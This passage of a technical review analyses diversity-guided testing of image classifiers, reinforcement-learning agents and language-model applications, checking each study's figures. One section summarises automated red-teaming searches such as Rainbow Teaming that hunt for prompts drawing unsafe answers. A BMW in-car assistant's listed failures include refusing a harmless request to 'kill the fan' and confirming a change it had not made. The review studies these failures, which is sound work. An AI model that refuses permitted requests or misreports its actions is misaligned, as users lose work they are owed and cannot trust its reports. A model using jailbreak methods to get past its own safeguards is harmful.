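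Random selection is also too weak a comparison, because ranking groups after the fact makes even meaningless groups look good. For the MNIST mutants with noise added to their training data, about 1.4% of the test images are contributors, compared with 7% of those in the selected regions. The best two of 90 random groups would probably contain about 5% contributors by luck. For the mutant in which two classes overlap, the share rises from 12% to 97%, while luck would give only about 20%, so failures really are concentrated in the selected regions. However, that defect affects particular classes, so grouping the images by digit might have worked nearly as well.

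For a fairer comparison, De Vita and colleagues also selected the same share of MNIST images by Gini score, which is calculated without knowing which images are contributors. About 45% of the selected images were contributors, compared with 25% in TopoMap's regions, and the selections killed 70% of the mutants. They call the gap relatively small and argue that TopoMap is useful when a tester cannot see the model's probabilities. But TopoMap's 25% comes from regions chosen after the fact, so a tester who had to choose them in advance would probably do worse.

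TopoMap's regions also killed most of the mutants that the full test sets could not, with success rates of 67% to 93% on five of the six datasets. This may be because a few failures stand out in a small region but disappear among thousands of correct predictions. Some of these kills may also be false alarms, since with 90 regions, a few will show a significant difference even between two batches of identical models. The procedure produced no such kills on the road images, where there were only nine regions. Running it on two batches of the original model would show how many of the kills are false alarms.

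The same regions often killed very different mutants. One MNIST region helped kill 68% of the mutants, probably because it contains digits that are hard for almost any version of the network. That makes it a good place to look for errors, but killing many mutants there is weak evidence of finding many distinct faults.

De Vita and colleagues also used six models that classify digits to test how well the TopoMap and DeepHyperion maps separate real mispredictions from correct predictions. TopoMap did better on three models and DeepHyperion on the other three. This suggests that, at least for digits, features chosen by people are no better than automatic clusters at isolating a model's errors.

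### Dividing up the outputs

In *Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage*, Gupta, Saha and Rai (2024) divide the model's outputs, instead of its inputs, into a grid with one row for each predicted class and one column for each range of confidence. With ten columns, a picture of a ship that the model classifies as a truck with a probability of 0.689 belongs in the "truck" row and the 0.6 to 0.7 column. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one input.

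Their program, CoDoFuzz, starts from 1,000 correctly classified images and alters them by rotating, blurring or cropping. It keeps an altered image if the image's cell holds fewer than ten. Correct predictions mostly have high confidence, so their cells fill up quickly. The remaining cells are for images that the model classifies with low confidence, many of them incorrectly. In effect, the grid combines an uncertainty score with a requirement to spread the tests over the predicted classes.

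Gupta and colleagues counted distinct errors as pairs of true and predicted labels, and compared their grid with ten coverage measures based on the inside of the network:

| Data | Label pairs found with the output grid | Label pairs found with the best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 57 | 50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55 | 51 |
| SVHN | 72 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83 | 84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,059 | 891 |
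| ImageNet | 1,660 | 1,119 |

The output grid found the most label pairs on five of the six datasets and nearly tied for first on CIFAR-10. It also found the most mispredictions on every dataset, which explains part of its lead. However, the extra mispredictions added few new pairs. On MNIST, the grid found 1,487 mispredictions, compared with 612 for the measure that ranked second in label pairs, but only seven more pairs. On CIFAR-10, a measure that looks for new patterns of neuron activity found 84 pairs with 30% fewer mispredictions than the grid.

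The comparison has a bias like the one from shared VGG-16 features, because coverage of the grid rises with new predicted classes, and the predicted class is half of every label pair. Like a count of label pairs, the grid also doesn't distinguish different causes with the same symptom. Adding the grid to a map of the inputs would take little extra work, since it needs only the predicted class and its probability.

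### Are the generated inputs valid?

A generated image can be useless because it looks like nothing in particular, or because its correct label is unclear or has changed. The tester may then record a failure that was not caused by a fault in the model.

Ordinary points in a VAE's latent space seem fairly likely to produce valid images. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, which introduced a tool for searching such a space, reports that its VAE-based inputs match people's idea of a realistic image well. However, a search for rare faults targets rare points, where invalid images are most likely because the decoder had few similar examples to learn from.

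Automatic detectors help filter out invalid tests, but they differ in how many they reject. Dola and colleagues generated 2,000 altered CIFAR-10 images and ran three detectors on them. One rejected 155 images, another 314 and the third 372, so the apparent share of invalid tests ranged from 8% to 19%. The detector they used in their main experiments took more than a second per image and accounted for over 99% of the time needed to compute coverage.

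These detectors check whether an image resembles the training data, not whether it is valid. A six turned upside down still resembles the training data, but it is now a nine, so its original label is wrong. A seven with a crossbar is valid, but a detector trained on American handwriting might discard it, along with the fault the tester was looking for.

Generated images also need correct labels. CoDoFuzz gives each altered image the label of the original. This requires no manual labeling and is reasonable as long as the alterations are mild, so the program limits how far an image may move from its starting point and never mirrors digits. Gupta and colleagues put the share of valid images under these limits at about 97% to 99%. CIT4DNN has no original image to copy a label from, so it looks for differences between the predictions of several models, which also avoids manual labeling. But predictions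 are also likely to differ on images with no clear label, which can then be mistaken for faults, and the comparison misses any mistake that all the models share. People need to check a sample of the reported failures before counting them.

### Faults inside covered regions

A region counts as covered after one test, even if most of its inputs remain untried. In the example with 48 pairs, 16 tests cover every pair of intervals but only 16 of the 64 combinations of all three variables. If the model fails only on digits that are thin, slanted and crossed, the tests have a 25% chance of including that combination. If the model misclassifies 30% of those digits, the chance of seeing a failure is 7.5%, even though the tests cover 100% of the pairs.

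Real regions are uneven too. In the MNIST region that helped to kill the most mutants, De Vita and colleagues found far more of the contributing inputs in some parts than in others, so a single test from that region could easily pass.

A fault can also depend on a detail that the latent space leaves out. To speed up training, Dola and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels before giving them to the VAE, while the models under test used 224 by 224 images. Details lost in the shrinking cannot affect coverage, even if they cause the model to fail. Dividing the latent variables into narrower intervals would not help, because none of the variables represents the lost details.

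DeepHyperion deals with part of this problem by searching within each cell for the input closest to failure. A pass after a long enough search is better evidence that the network handles the cell correctly than a pass on one arbitrary input. A tester with an existing pool could do something similar by labelling the input with the highest Gini score in each region. De Vita and colleagues suspect that combining a map of the inputs with information from the model would expose more varied failures, but they did not test this.

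## Diverse tests for simulated agents and language models

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per input, an agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. To test an agent that parks a car, the tester chooses a starting situation (the car's position and heading, the target bay and the bays already occupied) and runs a simulation. The agent fails if it hits another car or misses the bay. Most agents in this research learned by trial and error guided by a numerical reward (reinforcement learning).

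The simulator detects crashes by itself, so nobody has to label the tests. Testers are limited instead by how many simulations they have time to run. Each simulation also records everything the agent did before it failed, and researchers use these records to group failures by type.

### Fewer failures of more kinds

INDAGO, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella, reduces the number of simulations by using a surrogate model, a small network trained on the agent's training records to predict whether a starting situation will make the agent fail. It searches for situations with a high predicted chance of failure and simulates only those. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) point out in *The Pursuit of Diversity* that the resulting failures may all be alike. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, also rewards a situation for differing from those already selected. They tried two measures of difference: the average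 distance to the selected situations, and the distance to the nearest cluster of them in a compressed space.

Like DeepGD, the tool produces a Pareto front of candidates. It then picks either the candidate most likely to fail or the "knee" of the front, the best compromise between difference and likelihood of failure.

Bartlett and colleagues tested a parking agent, a self-driving car on a track and a walking humanoid robot, with 50 runs each. They clustered the agents' paths in failing simulations and counted each cluster as a unique failure. With average distance and the knee, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of seven unique failures in the parking task, compared with INDAGO's five, even though it found fewer failures in total (10 compared with 14.5). A larger number of failures therefore cannot explain the gain, as it could in most of the image experiments.

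INDAGO-Nexus found 5.5 unique failures in the self-driving car, compared with three for INDAGO, but the number varied widely from run to run. Diversity did not help with the humanoid. Both tools found a median of one unique failure, and INDAGO-Nexus found one failure in total, while INDAGO found two.

How INDAGO-Nexus selected tests from the Pareto front mattered as much as adding diversity as a second objective. When it selected the parking situation most likely to cause a failure, it found only three or four unique failures, fewer than INDAGO. For the car, it found six this way, slightly more than when it selected the knee point.

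Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus reached its first failure 18% to 67% sooner than INDAGO. However, INDAGO's times were almost identical across all 50 runs, which is odd for a randomised search and may mean that a fixed time limit determined them.

The count of unique failures may also favour INDAGO-Nexus. Among other settings, the search varies the parking agent's starting position, which is also the first point on the path that the researchers cluster. If the agent always turns too late, crashes from opposite ends of the car park could form two clusters despite having one cause. The shared VGG-16 features raised the same problem for images.

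### Rewarding unfamiliar situations

CureFuzz, a testing tool by He and colleagues, measures novelty with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to imitate its outputs on the situations that come up during testing. The imitation is good for familiar situations and poor for unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as a novelty score. CureFuzz averages this error over a whole simulation.

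CureFuzz makes new tests by slightly altering old ones. It gives each old test an "energy":

energy = e^(−α × reward) + e^(β × novelty) + γ × sensitivity

The reward is the agent's total score in the simulation, so tests on which the agent did badly get more energy. Sensitivity is how much the final situation changes when the starting situation is altered slightly. α, β and γ set the weight of each part. If three tests have energies of 6, 3 and 1, CureFuzz picks them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

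He and colleagues ran CureFuzz for 12 hours on each of five agents and then repeated the experiment without the novelty score. They also tried MDPFuzz, which estimates novelty from the density of previous situations, and G-Model, which looks only at the novelty of the final situation. To count distinct crashes, they divided the space of situations into a grid with up to 100 intervals per dimension and counted the cells that contained a crash. Each entry below gives the average number of crashes, followed by the number of distinct crashes on the finest grid:

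| Agent | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty | MDPFuzz | G-Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, learned by reinforcement | 295 / 89 | 46 / 27 | 120 / 30 | 158 / 21 |
| Driving, learned by imitation | 181 / 60 | 53 / 24 | 86 / 22 | 113 / 23 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 268 / 17 | 46 / 8 | 183 / 9 | 138 / 7 |
| Three cooperating agents | 85 / 85 | 29 / 29 | 52 / 52 | 185 / 185 |
| Two-legged walker | 658 / 658 | 367 / 367 | 126 / 126 | 281 / 281 |

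Novelty greatly increased the numbers of crashes and distinct crashes. But for the first driving agent, crashes rose more than sixfold while distinct crashes rose about threefold, so the extra variety could have come entirely from finding more crashes. Comparing equal numbers of crashes from each version would show whether novelty also made the crashes less repetitive.

The grid is a poor guide to how many faults there are, because the count depends on how finely the grid is divided. For the first driving agent, CureFuzz led MDPFuzz by 89 to 30 with 100 intervals per dimension, but only by 10 to 9 with five. He and colleagues had no grid for the walker and counted every crash as distinct.

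CureFuzz did worse than G-Model only on the cooperating agents, which must reach landmarks without colliding. G-Model's crashes mostly happened near the edge of the area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out. Yet G-Model scored more than twice as many distinct crashes, because the grid used to count them is so fine that almost every crash falls in its own cell.

### A novelty result that did not replicate

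Pang and colleagues, in the original study of MDPFuzz, reported that novelty guidance helped it find more failures. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in its code. In the task with cooperating agents, the program stored the final situation of each simulation instead of the initial one, so later tests could start from a crash or a completed task. Guidance appeared to help with this bug in place, but after the researchers fixed it, the version without guidance found more failures.

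They then reimplemented the method from its published description and ran 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. The version without guidance always found at least as many failures, including 33% more in the driving task and 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance. Estimating novelty also more than doubled the running time on every task except driving. Changing the settings did not change the overall result.

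Mazouni and colleagues counted failures without sorting them into kinds. They also plotted the failures, and for driving and the cooperating agents, those from random testing looked more widely spread than those from either version of MDPFuzz.

He and colleagues used Pang and colleagues' program for their comparison with MDPFuzz and reused its code for altering tests, so the comparison may have inherited some of the bugs. Their experiment with and without novelty is better evidence because both versions used the same code. Together, the studies suggest that novelty can help a search for crashes, but that the benefit depends heavily on how the tool measures novelty.

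### Different behaviour, same crash

Quality-diversity search keeps the best test it finds in each cell of a grid, as DeepHyperion does for images. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024), the cells represent an agent's behaviour instead of input features. For a simulated spacecraft landing on the Moon, the grid's two axes are the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground.

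The researchers tried a standard quality-diversity program called MAP-Elites, which favours low-reward tests within each cell, and Novelty Search, which looks only for new behaviour. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing, after 5,000 tests:

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | +206% | +152% | about the same |
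| Two-legged walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Taxi on a grid of streets | +12% | −23% | −27% |

Searching only for novelty was unreliable. On the walker, Novelty Search found anywhere from 90% more failures than random testing to about 20% fewer, depending on which two aspects of behaviour formed the grid. MAP-Elites beat random testing with all four grids the researchers tried.

Finding more failures did not always mean finding more kinds of failure. On the walker and the taxi, neither method filled significantly more failing cells than random testing. On the Moon landing, MAP-Elites filled 189% more failing cells than random testing, but it also found 206% more failures, a roughly equal increase.

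In the Moon landings, the number of kinds of failure counted can also depend on which moment researchers examine. Mazouni and colleagues found that although the failing landings began in varied ways, their final situations were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. They suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. A grid based on the first contact would count many kinds of failure, while one based on the final collision might count only one. Neither grid can show whether the network's mistake lies in the descent, the slide or both.

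Researchers who test driving software also encounter near-duplicates. Two simulations of another car cutting in can look distinct when described by raw positions, even if the car's sideways distance differs only slightly. *Dynasto* (2026) uses about 100 hand-sorted scenarios to decide how similar two failures must be to count as duplicates, then groups the remaining failures by their events, such as a cut-in. *DreamTest* (2026) also separates new failures from distinct failure behaviours, and compares methods on both using the same number of simulations. These steps remove trivial variations, but the groups still describe what happened on the road rather than what went wrong in the network.

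### Choosing varied prompts

For a language model, a test is a prompt, and a failure is a wrong or unacceptable answer. Many applications use a template, a fixed set of instructions with gaps for each user's text. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) tested 46 templates for tasks such as arithmetic, logic puzzles and classifying text. They used a version of adaptive random testing to order the available inputs, repeatedly choosing the input furthest from those already run.

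They scored each ordering by how early the failures appeared, on a scale from 0 to 100 where a random order scores about 50. Compression distance raised the score by 7.24% on average, or about 3.6 points. Distances based on pairs of adjacent characters or words, or on a language model's numerical summary of each sentence, did not improve it significantly. Compression distance had been useless for the image sets that Aghababaeyan and colleagues scored, so a measure that fails on one kind of data may still work on another.

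The results varied greatly by task. Compression distance beat random order on 29 of the 46 tasks. It raised the score from 48 to 83 on a task about following directions, but lowered it from 50 to 36 on one of the logic puzzles. A tester with a new template would not know which distance to use, or whether any would help.

Yoon and colleagues counted failures rather than faults because, they say, faults in a prompt have no precise definition. With every distance measure, they found failures slightly sooner when they measured distance only from inputs that the model had answered correctly, which allowed new tests to resemble earlier failures. They argue that similar failures help developers see a pattern, even when the failures count towards the same fault. In one example, the model repeatedly mistook descriptions of companies for descriptions of buildings because the texts mentioned locations.

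The varied inputs also produced answers with 9.5% more distinct words. This is weak evidence of varied failures, since prompts on different subjects will produce different words even when the model makes the same mistake.

### Comparing equal numbers of failures

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) separate the variety of failures from their number more carefully than the other studies do. They tested chat models for unsafe answers. They also tested in-car assistants, two of them from BMW, that recommend places to drivers or operate the car's lights, windows and heating. Their search tool, STELLAR, combines features such as politeness, slang, subject and missing words. One language model turns each combination into a request, and another judges the answer.

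The original STELLAR looks only for failures. A newer version also rewards requests that differ from earlier failures, and regularly replaces its weakest tests with new ones far from those failures. To compare variety, the researchers pooled the failures from all methods, clustered them, and drew samples of equal size from each method. Each entry in the table gives the average number of failures found in two hours, followed by the share of clusters that the equal-sized samples covered:

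| Application | Failures only | Failures and diversity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chat models | 207 / 50% | 120 / 58% | 77 / 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 / 75% | 91 / 86% | 50 / 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 / 94% | 147 / 99% | 125 / 94% |
| Car controls, open-source | 90 / 47% | 50 / 50% | 25 / 54% |

On BMW's car controls, every method covered 95% or 96% of the clusters. Across all five applications, the diverse search and random testing both averaged 78%, compared with 72% for the search that looked only for failures.

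A search for failures therefore tends to repeat itself, and rewarding diversity reduces this repetition. Random testing avoids repetition as well as the diverse search does, without measuring distances, but finds fewer failures. The diverse search is a compromise, finding between a quarter and nearly half fewer failures than the original STELLAR on the applications in the table.

Comparing equal-sized samples does not show which method finds the most kinds of failure in two hours, because a tester keeps every failure. The original STELLAR's 207 unsafe answers are more repetitive than the diverse search's 120, but they might still cover more clusters. Sorokin and colleagues do not report coverage for the full sets.

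Another weakness is that the clusters come from the same text-embedding model (a network that turns text into numbers) that the search uses to remove near-duplicate requests. Some of the failures are also probably false alarms. The judge scored 0.79 on safety and 0.71 on navigation, where 1 means no missed failures and no false alarms.

### Grids of topics and styles

Researchers looking for unsafe answers often choose the categories in advance. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) fills a grid of ten risk categories by ten styles of request, keeping in each cell the prompt that draws the most unsafe answer. It builds on MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Mazouni and colleagues used for agents. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts drew unsafe answers from two Llama models, and 98% drew them from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

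The grid guarantees variety of topic and style, and developers can see from an empty or safe cell where the search found no weakness. But Samvelyan and colleagues measured the share of prompts that succeeded, not the number of separate causes. As on DeepHyperion's map, failures in one cell can have several causes, and a single cause can produce failures in many cells. If a model drops its safeguards whenever a request uses a particular style, it may fail on all ten topics in that style for the same reason.

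*RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell, which allows for more than one weakness per cell. It presents the wider spread of its prompts on a two-dimensional t-SNE plot as evidence of broader coverage. This evidence is weak because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but distorts larger distances. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) runs a grid search for 15,000 rounds and defines diversity as the number of failing cells, meaning those in which the model's behaviour deviates beyond a threshold. This number also depends on how fine the grid is.

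Some papers measure variety in the model's answers. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses differences in their wording and meaning to judge how well a method uncovers distinct failure modes. However, two unsafe answers with almost no words in common can come from the same gap in the model's safety training.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) groups a model's errors into clusters and reports a correlation of 0.864 between a model's error rate and its number of clusters. It treats this as a sign that the cluster count reflects real variety. One would also expect this correlation if more errors simply produced more clusters, much as larger image test sets expose more faults. Clustering the same number of errors from each model would help separate the two explanations.

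### From symptoms to causes

Sorokin and colleagues also asked a BMW specialist to review clusters of failures from the company's car-control assistant. The specialist merged related clusters, leaving six types:

- ignoring part of a request
- leaving a device off when the user wanted it on
- asking an unnecessary question
- changing something the user had not mentioned
- confirming a change that had not happened
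- refusing a harmless request, such as to "kill the fan"

These types are more useful to an engineer than cluster numbers, but they still describe symptoms rather than causes. The assistant might ignore part of a request because the request contains three instructions, or because a word is missing. The symptoms are also hard to separate. The paper illustrates the fourth and fifth types with the same reply, in which the assistant says it has closed the windows and turned off the headlights. In the fifth example, the user had complained about both. The fourth example appears to be the same request with that complaint missing, in which case closing the windows was not an unrequested change.

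A single failed driving simulation can show several symptoms. In *Bug2Scenario* (2026), 169 of 1,000 simulations failed, and these received 259 symptom labels: 150 for running a red light, 76 for leaving the lane, 23 for a collision and 10 for getting stuck. A manual check found 13 cases with the wrong combination of labels and marked another 19 as uncertain. *Bug2Scenario* therefore assesses the mechanism behind a failure separately from its symptoms, and aims to generate new scenarios that preserve the root cause.

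Repairing one suspected cause at a time would give stronger evidence, as in the retraining check on image clusters. He and colleagues did repair the aircraft system, and CureFuzz then found 73% fewer crashes. But they trained the system on all the crashes together, so the result does not show which crashes shared a cause. This experiment is easy to run on a prompt template. A developer could add one sentence explaining how to tell a company from a building, then rerun every failure several times with and without it. Failures that consistently disappear only with the added sentence probably share a cause, even if their wording differs.

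## Whether diverse selection makes a test set less biased

Diversity is meant to expose more faults and also to keep testing from being "disproportionately skewed towards specific test cases or testing scenarios" (Aghababaeyan et al., *DeepGD*).

A test set can be biased in several ways. A few classes or scenarios may make up most of it, as when 95 of 100 road images show daylight. The model's accuracy on the set may differ from its accuracy on the whole pool. Or the feature extractor may fail to capture a difference that matters, so that the images vary only in ways it captures. Reducing one bias can increase another. For example, adding night scenes makes the lighting more balanced but the set less like ordinary driving.

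### DeepGD's diversity scores

To support their claim, Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared the geometric diversity of the test sets that DeepGD and rival methods selected. DeepGD's sets scored highest in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and set size. ATS came second in 12 of them, and Gini came last in 11.

DeepGD searches for sets with high geometric diversity, so ranking first on this measure shows that the search works, but not that the sets are balanced across scenarios. The rest of the ranking is more informative because neither ATS nor Gini uses this measure. Selecting by uncertainty alone tends to pick similar images, and selecting for varied output probabilities, as ATS does, seems to make the images themselves somewhat more varied.

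The researchers rely on their earlier finding that geometric diversity rises with the number of classes in a set. But every set in that experiment had equal numbers of images from each of its classes, so the experiment did not test whether the score falls when one class dominates. Because the measure does not use labels, a set with 60 cats in very different poses and a few images of everything else could score higher than a set with ten images from each class.

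Counting the images per class would have been a simple independent check, since the benchmark images all have labels. DeepGD might not do well on it, because its search also favours uncertain images. If a network often confuses cats with dogs, many of the uncertain images will show cats or dogs. The search may then pick varied images of cats and dogs but very few of lorries.

### Neuron coverage and the balance of predictions

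Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested balance more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, though for neuron coverage instead of geometric diversity. They started with sets of 100 images, split equally among the classes. They then used two standard attack programs to alter the images so that the model would misread them, with an added term that rewarded alterations that activated more neurons. With eight models and many settings, this produced 2,095 altered sets. For each set, they checked whether the model's predictions were still spread evenly over the classes.

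They measured this with Pielou's evenness, which ecologists use to describe how evenly the animals in a habitat are divided among species. If *p*꜀ is the share of predictions that go to class *c*, and there are C classes,

evenness = −(Σ *p*꜀ ln *p*꜀) ÷ ln C

With ten classes, evenness is 1 if each class receives 10% of the predictions and 0 if one class receives them all. If the model classifies half of the images as threes and half as eights, evenness is ln 2 ÷ ln 10, or 0.30.

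Harel-Canada and colleagues report 64 correlations between neuron coverage and evenness, covering eight models, two attacks and four activation thresholds. Most are positive, but only three strongly so, and 21 are negative. The average over the models is positive for every combination of attack and threshold, ranging from 0.01 to 0.35. These results are less negative than their conclusion that raising coverage makes predictions more biased.

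Even these positive averages may have little to do with balance. When an attack fails, the model still predicts the correct class, and the correct classes were balanced from the start. A set on which most attacks fail will therefore have high evenness. The five strongest correlations fit this explanation:

| Model, attack and threshold | Coverage and evenness | Coverage and attack success |
|---|---|---|
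| DenseNet121, Carlini-Wagner, 0 | 0.79 | −0.83 |
| FCNet10, Carlini-Wagner, 0 | 0.77 | −0.67 |
| FCNet5, projected gradient descent, 0.2 | 0.74 | −0.52 |
| FCNet10, Carlini-Wagner, 0.2 | −0.70 | 0.76 |
| FCNet10, Carlini-Wagner, 0.5 | −0.76 | 0.75 |

Coverage correlated with evenness and with attack success in opposite directions. Rewarding coverage also lowered the attack success rate from 65% without the reward to 35% at its highest setting. Comparing only sets with the same number of successful attacks would show whether coverage itself affects evenness.

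A smaller experiment shows how raising coverage could skew predictions. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 images of each MNIST digit, all of which the network classified correctly, so the evenness of its predictions was 1. They altered the images until neuron coverage was about 40% higher. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as eights. Eights activate more of this network's neurons than most other digits do, so an easy way to raise coverage is to alter other digits so that the network classifies them as eights.

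They report an evenness of 0.26 for this set, which cannot be right. If one digit receives 45% of the predictions, evenness is at least 0.30, the value when a single other digit receives all the rest. It would be 0.82 if the other nine digits shared the rest equally. They also do not report how many eights the same attack produces without the reward for coverage.

The experiment measures the balance of the model's predictions, not of the test images. The altered set still had 30 images of each digit, although the model classified nearly half of them as eights. A tester checking for missing scenarios needs to know what the images show, and these predictions are a poor guide to that.

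### Mixtures of ordinary and altered images

Maximising a coverage score can also change the proportions of different kinds of input. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) mixed ordinary and altered inputs in random proportions, keeping the set size fixed, and calculated seven coverage measures for each mixture.

One experiment used a model that predicts steering angles, with both ordinary road images and images altered by blocking out parts of the camera's view. Across 500 sets of 1,000 images, the share of altered images correlated at −0.99 with k-multisection neuron coverage and at 0.99 with likelihood-based surprise coverage. A tester who picked the set with the highest neuron coverage would therefore get almost entirely ordinary images, and one who picked the set with the highest surprise coverage would get almost entirely altered ones.

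Neither measure gives balanced test sets the highest scores in this case. A measure that did would peak when about half of the images were altered, and the correlation would be close to zero. This model is an extreme example, and the correlations were much weaker for most of the other models, including all the ImageNet ones. But it shows that two measures can both give higher scores for filling more intervals and still favour opposite kinds of test.

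### Zhao and colleagues' study

*Can test input selection methods for deep neural network guarantee test diversity?* (Zhao, Mu and colleagues, 2022) is a large-scale study of methods for choosing test inputs. According to Aghababaeyan and colleagues, Zhao's team found that these methods reduce the diversity of the test set and called for new ones that guarantee it. Some of the methods studied are designed to estimate accuracy from a few labels. One approach of this kind is cross-entropy-based sampling (CES), which picks a small set whose distribution matches that of the whole pool.

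A set can match the pool well and still leave out rare scenarios. If a scenario makes up 1% of the pool, a random set of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no examples of it, and adding one would barely improve the match. Replacing 10,000 tests with 50 inevitably loses some variety, so only the loss beyond that of a random set of the same size counts against a method.

Zhao and colleagues' result gives testers reason to doubt that a representative test set must also be varied, but it does not show that a varied set would be representative.

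### Estimating the model's accuracy

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the sets from each of their 15 methods estimate accuracy. They compared the model's accuracy on the selected inputs with its accuracy on the whole pool and recorded the size of the difference. If a model is 90% accurate on the pool and 86% accurate on the selected set, the error is 4 percentage points. These are the average errors for some of the methods over the 22 classification settings, with sets of 50 to 200 inputs:

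| Method | What it selects for | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Nothing | 1.97 |
| Standard deviation | Varied features | 2.16 |
| Geometric diversity | Varied features | 2.19 |
| CES | A match with the pool | 3.28 |
| Neuron coverage | Activated neurons | 13.80 |
| Gini | Uncertainty | 35.87 |
| DSA | Distance from the training data | 73.07 |

The large errors come from methods that seek out failures. In one pool of Android apps, half of them from 2019, the malware detector was about 96% accurate, but it misclassified every app that DSA selected. Treating those apps as a representative sample would give an estimated accuracy of 0%.

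Selecting for varied features avoids this distortion, but it does no better than random selection. The gap of about 0.2 points between random selection and the two feature-based measures could easily be due to chance. The results are similar for the steering models, at 1.60 for random selection, 2.18 for geometric diversity and 2.22 for standard deviation. For these models, Zhang and colleagues define accuracy as 1 minus a measure of the average error in the steering angle.

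Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend diversity-based methods for estimating accuracy. They support this by counting random selection among the methods that encourage diversity, although it does nothing to avoid choosing similar inputs. Neuron coverage, which they also class as a diversity measure, had an average error of 13.80 points for classifiers and 20.01 for steering models.

The good results for geometric diversity may also be poor evidence about highly diverse sets, because the search may have been too weak to find them. A set of unusual inputs would probably cause more errors and make the model look worse.

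Some of the pools have deliberately uneven classes. In one pool of digits, 34% of the images are zeros and only 2% are nines. Selecting for diversity should change the class proportions most in such pools, because near-copies of common inputs add little to the diversity score. In the three classification settings with uneven pools, CES had the smallest average error, at 1.06 points, followed by random selection at 1.59 and geometric diversity at 1.71. Selecting inputs that match the pool may therefore help when classes are uneven, though three settings are too few to be sure. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many inputs of each class the methods selected, so these results do not show whether the diverse sets were more balanced.

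The accuracies listed for two of the pools with adversarial examples do not fit the other results. The model is listed as 57% accurate on one pool of Android apps, but only 9% of the apps randomly selected from it produced errors. An accuracy of about 91% would fit both this figure and the errors reported for the other methods. The mistake is probably in the list of accuracies, in which case it does not affect the averages.

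### Equal coverage with a correction

A tester can cover rare scenarios well and still estimate average accuracy, as long as the calculation takes account of how common each scenario is. Suppose a pool of road images has four scenarios, and the model has one fault in each:

| Scenario | Share of the pool | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 2% |
| Night | 7% | 10% |
| Fog | 2% | 30% |
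| Snow | 1% | 40% |

The failure rate on the whole pool is 0.9 × 2% + 0.07 × 10% + 0.02 × 30% + 0.01 × 40% = 3.5%, so the model is 96.5% accurate.

With 100 labels, a random sample contains about two foggy images and one snowy one. It has a 45% chance of exposing the fog fault and a 33% chance of exposing the snow fault. If the tester instead labels 25 random images from each scenario, both faults are almost certain to appear. But this sample will contain about 20.5 failures on average, so the model will seem only 79.5% accurate.

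To correct this, the tester weights each scenario's failure rate by its share of the pool:

estimated failure rate = Σ (share of the pool in scenario *s*) × (failures in *s* ÷ tests in *s*)

On average, this gives the correct 3.5%. The correction has a cost, because the estimate now depends mostly on the 25 daytime images. A single extra failure among them raises the estimated failure rate by 0.9 × 1/25, or 3.6 percentage points. A less extreme division of the labels works better:

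| Tests (day, night, fog, snow) | Expected faults found, out of 4 | Average accuracy without weights | Average accuracy with weights | Standard error of the estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, about 90, 7, 2, 1 | 2.1 | 96.5% | Not needed | 1.8 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 3.3 | 79.5% | 96.5% | 2.6 |
| 55, 15, 15, 15 | 3.5 | 86.9% | 96.5% | 1.8 |

The division with 55 daytime images finds the most faults and estimates accuracy as precisely as random sampling. Equal coverage finds fewer, because its 25 daytime images have only a 40% chance of exposing the daytime fault, compared with 84% for a random sample. That fault causes about half of all failures in the pool, so a tester who covers every scenario equally could easily miss the fault that drivers will meet most often.

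Weighting also lets the tester reuse the same labels to estimate the failure rate in a different place. For a northern country where 50% of driving is on clear days, 40% at night, 5% in fog and 5% in snow, the new weights give an average failure rate of 8.5%. A random sample from the original pool would contain too few foggy and snowy images for a reliable estimate.

To apply the correction, the tester needs to know which scenario each image belongs to, but not whether the model gets it right. A camera's clock and local weather records might be enough to sort the whole pool by scenario. The tester must also choose images at random within each scenario. If the tester picked the most uncertain daytime images and 20% of them failed instead of 2%, the estimated daytime failure rate would be 18 percentage points too high, and the scenario weights would not remove the error.

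A method can favour likely failures and still give a fair estimate if every input has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the tester gives more weight to inputs that were less likely to be chosen. This doesn't work for a method that takes only the inputs with the highest Gini scores, because the other inputs have no chance of selection and weighting can't make up for their absence.

This may also explain why DeepEST did surprisingly poorly in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The method is designed to find failures and estimate accuracy together, but its accuracy estimates for classifiers were off by an average of 22.68 points. DeepEST samples inputs unevenly and is meant to correct for this with weights, but Zhang and colleagues define the estimate as unweighted accuracy on the selected set. Leaving out the weights would make the model look much worse than it is, as it did in the road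 example.

### Which differences the extractor registers

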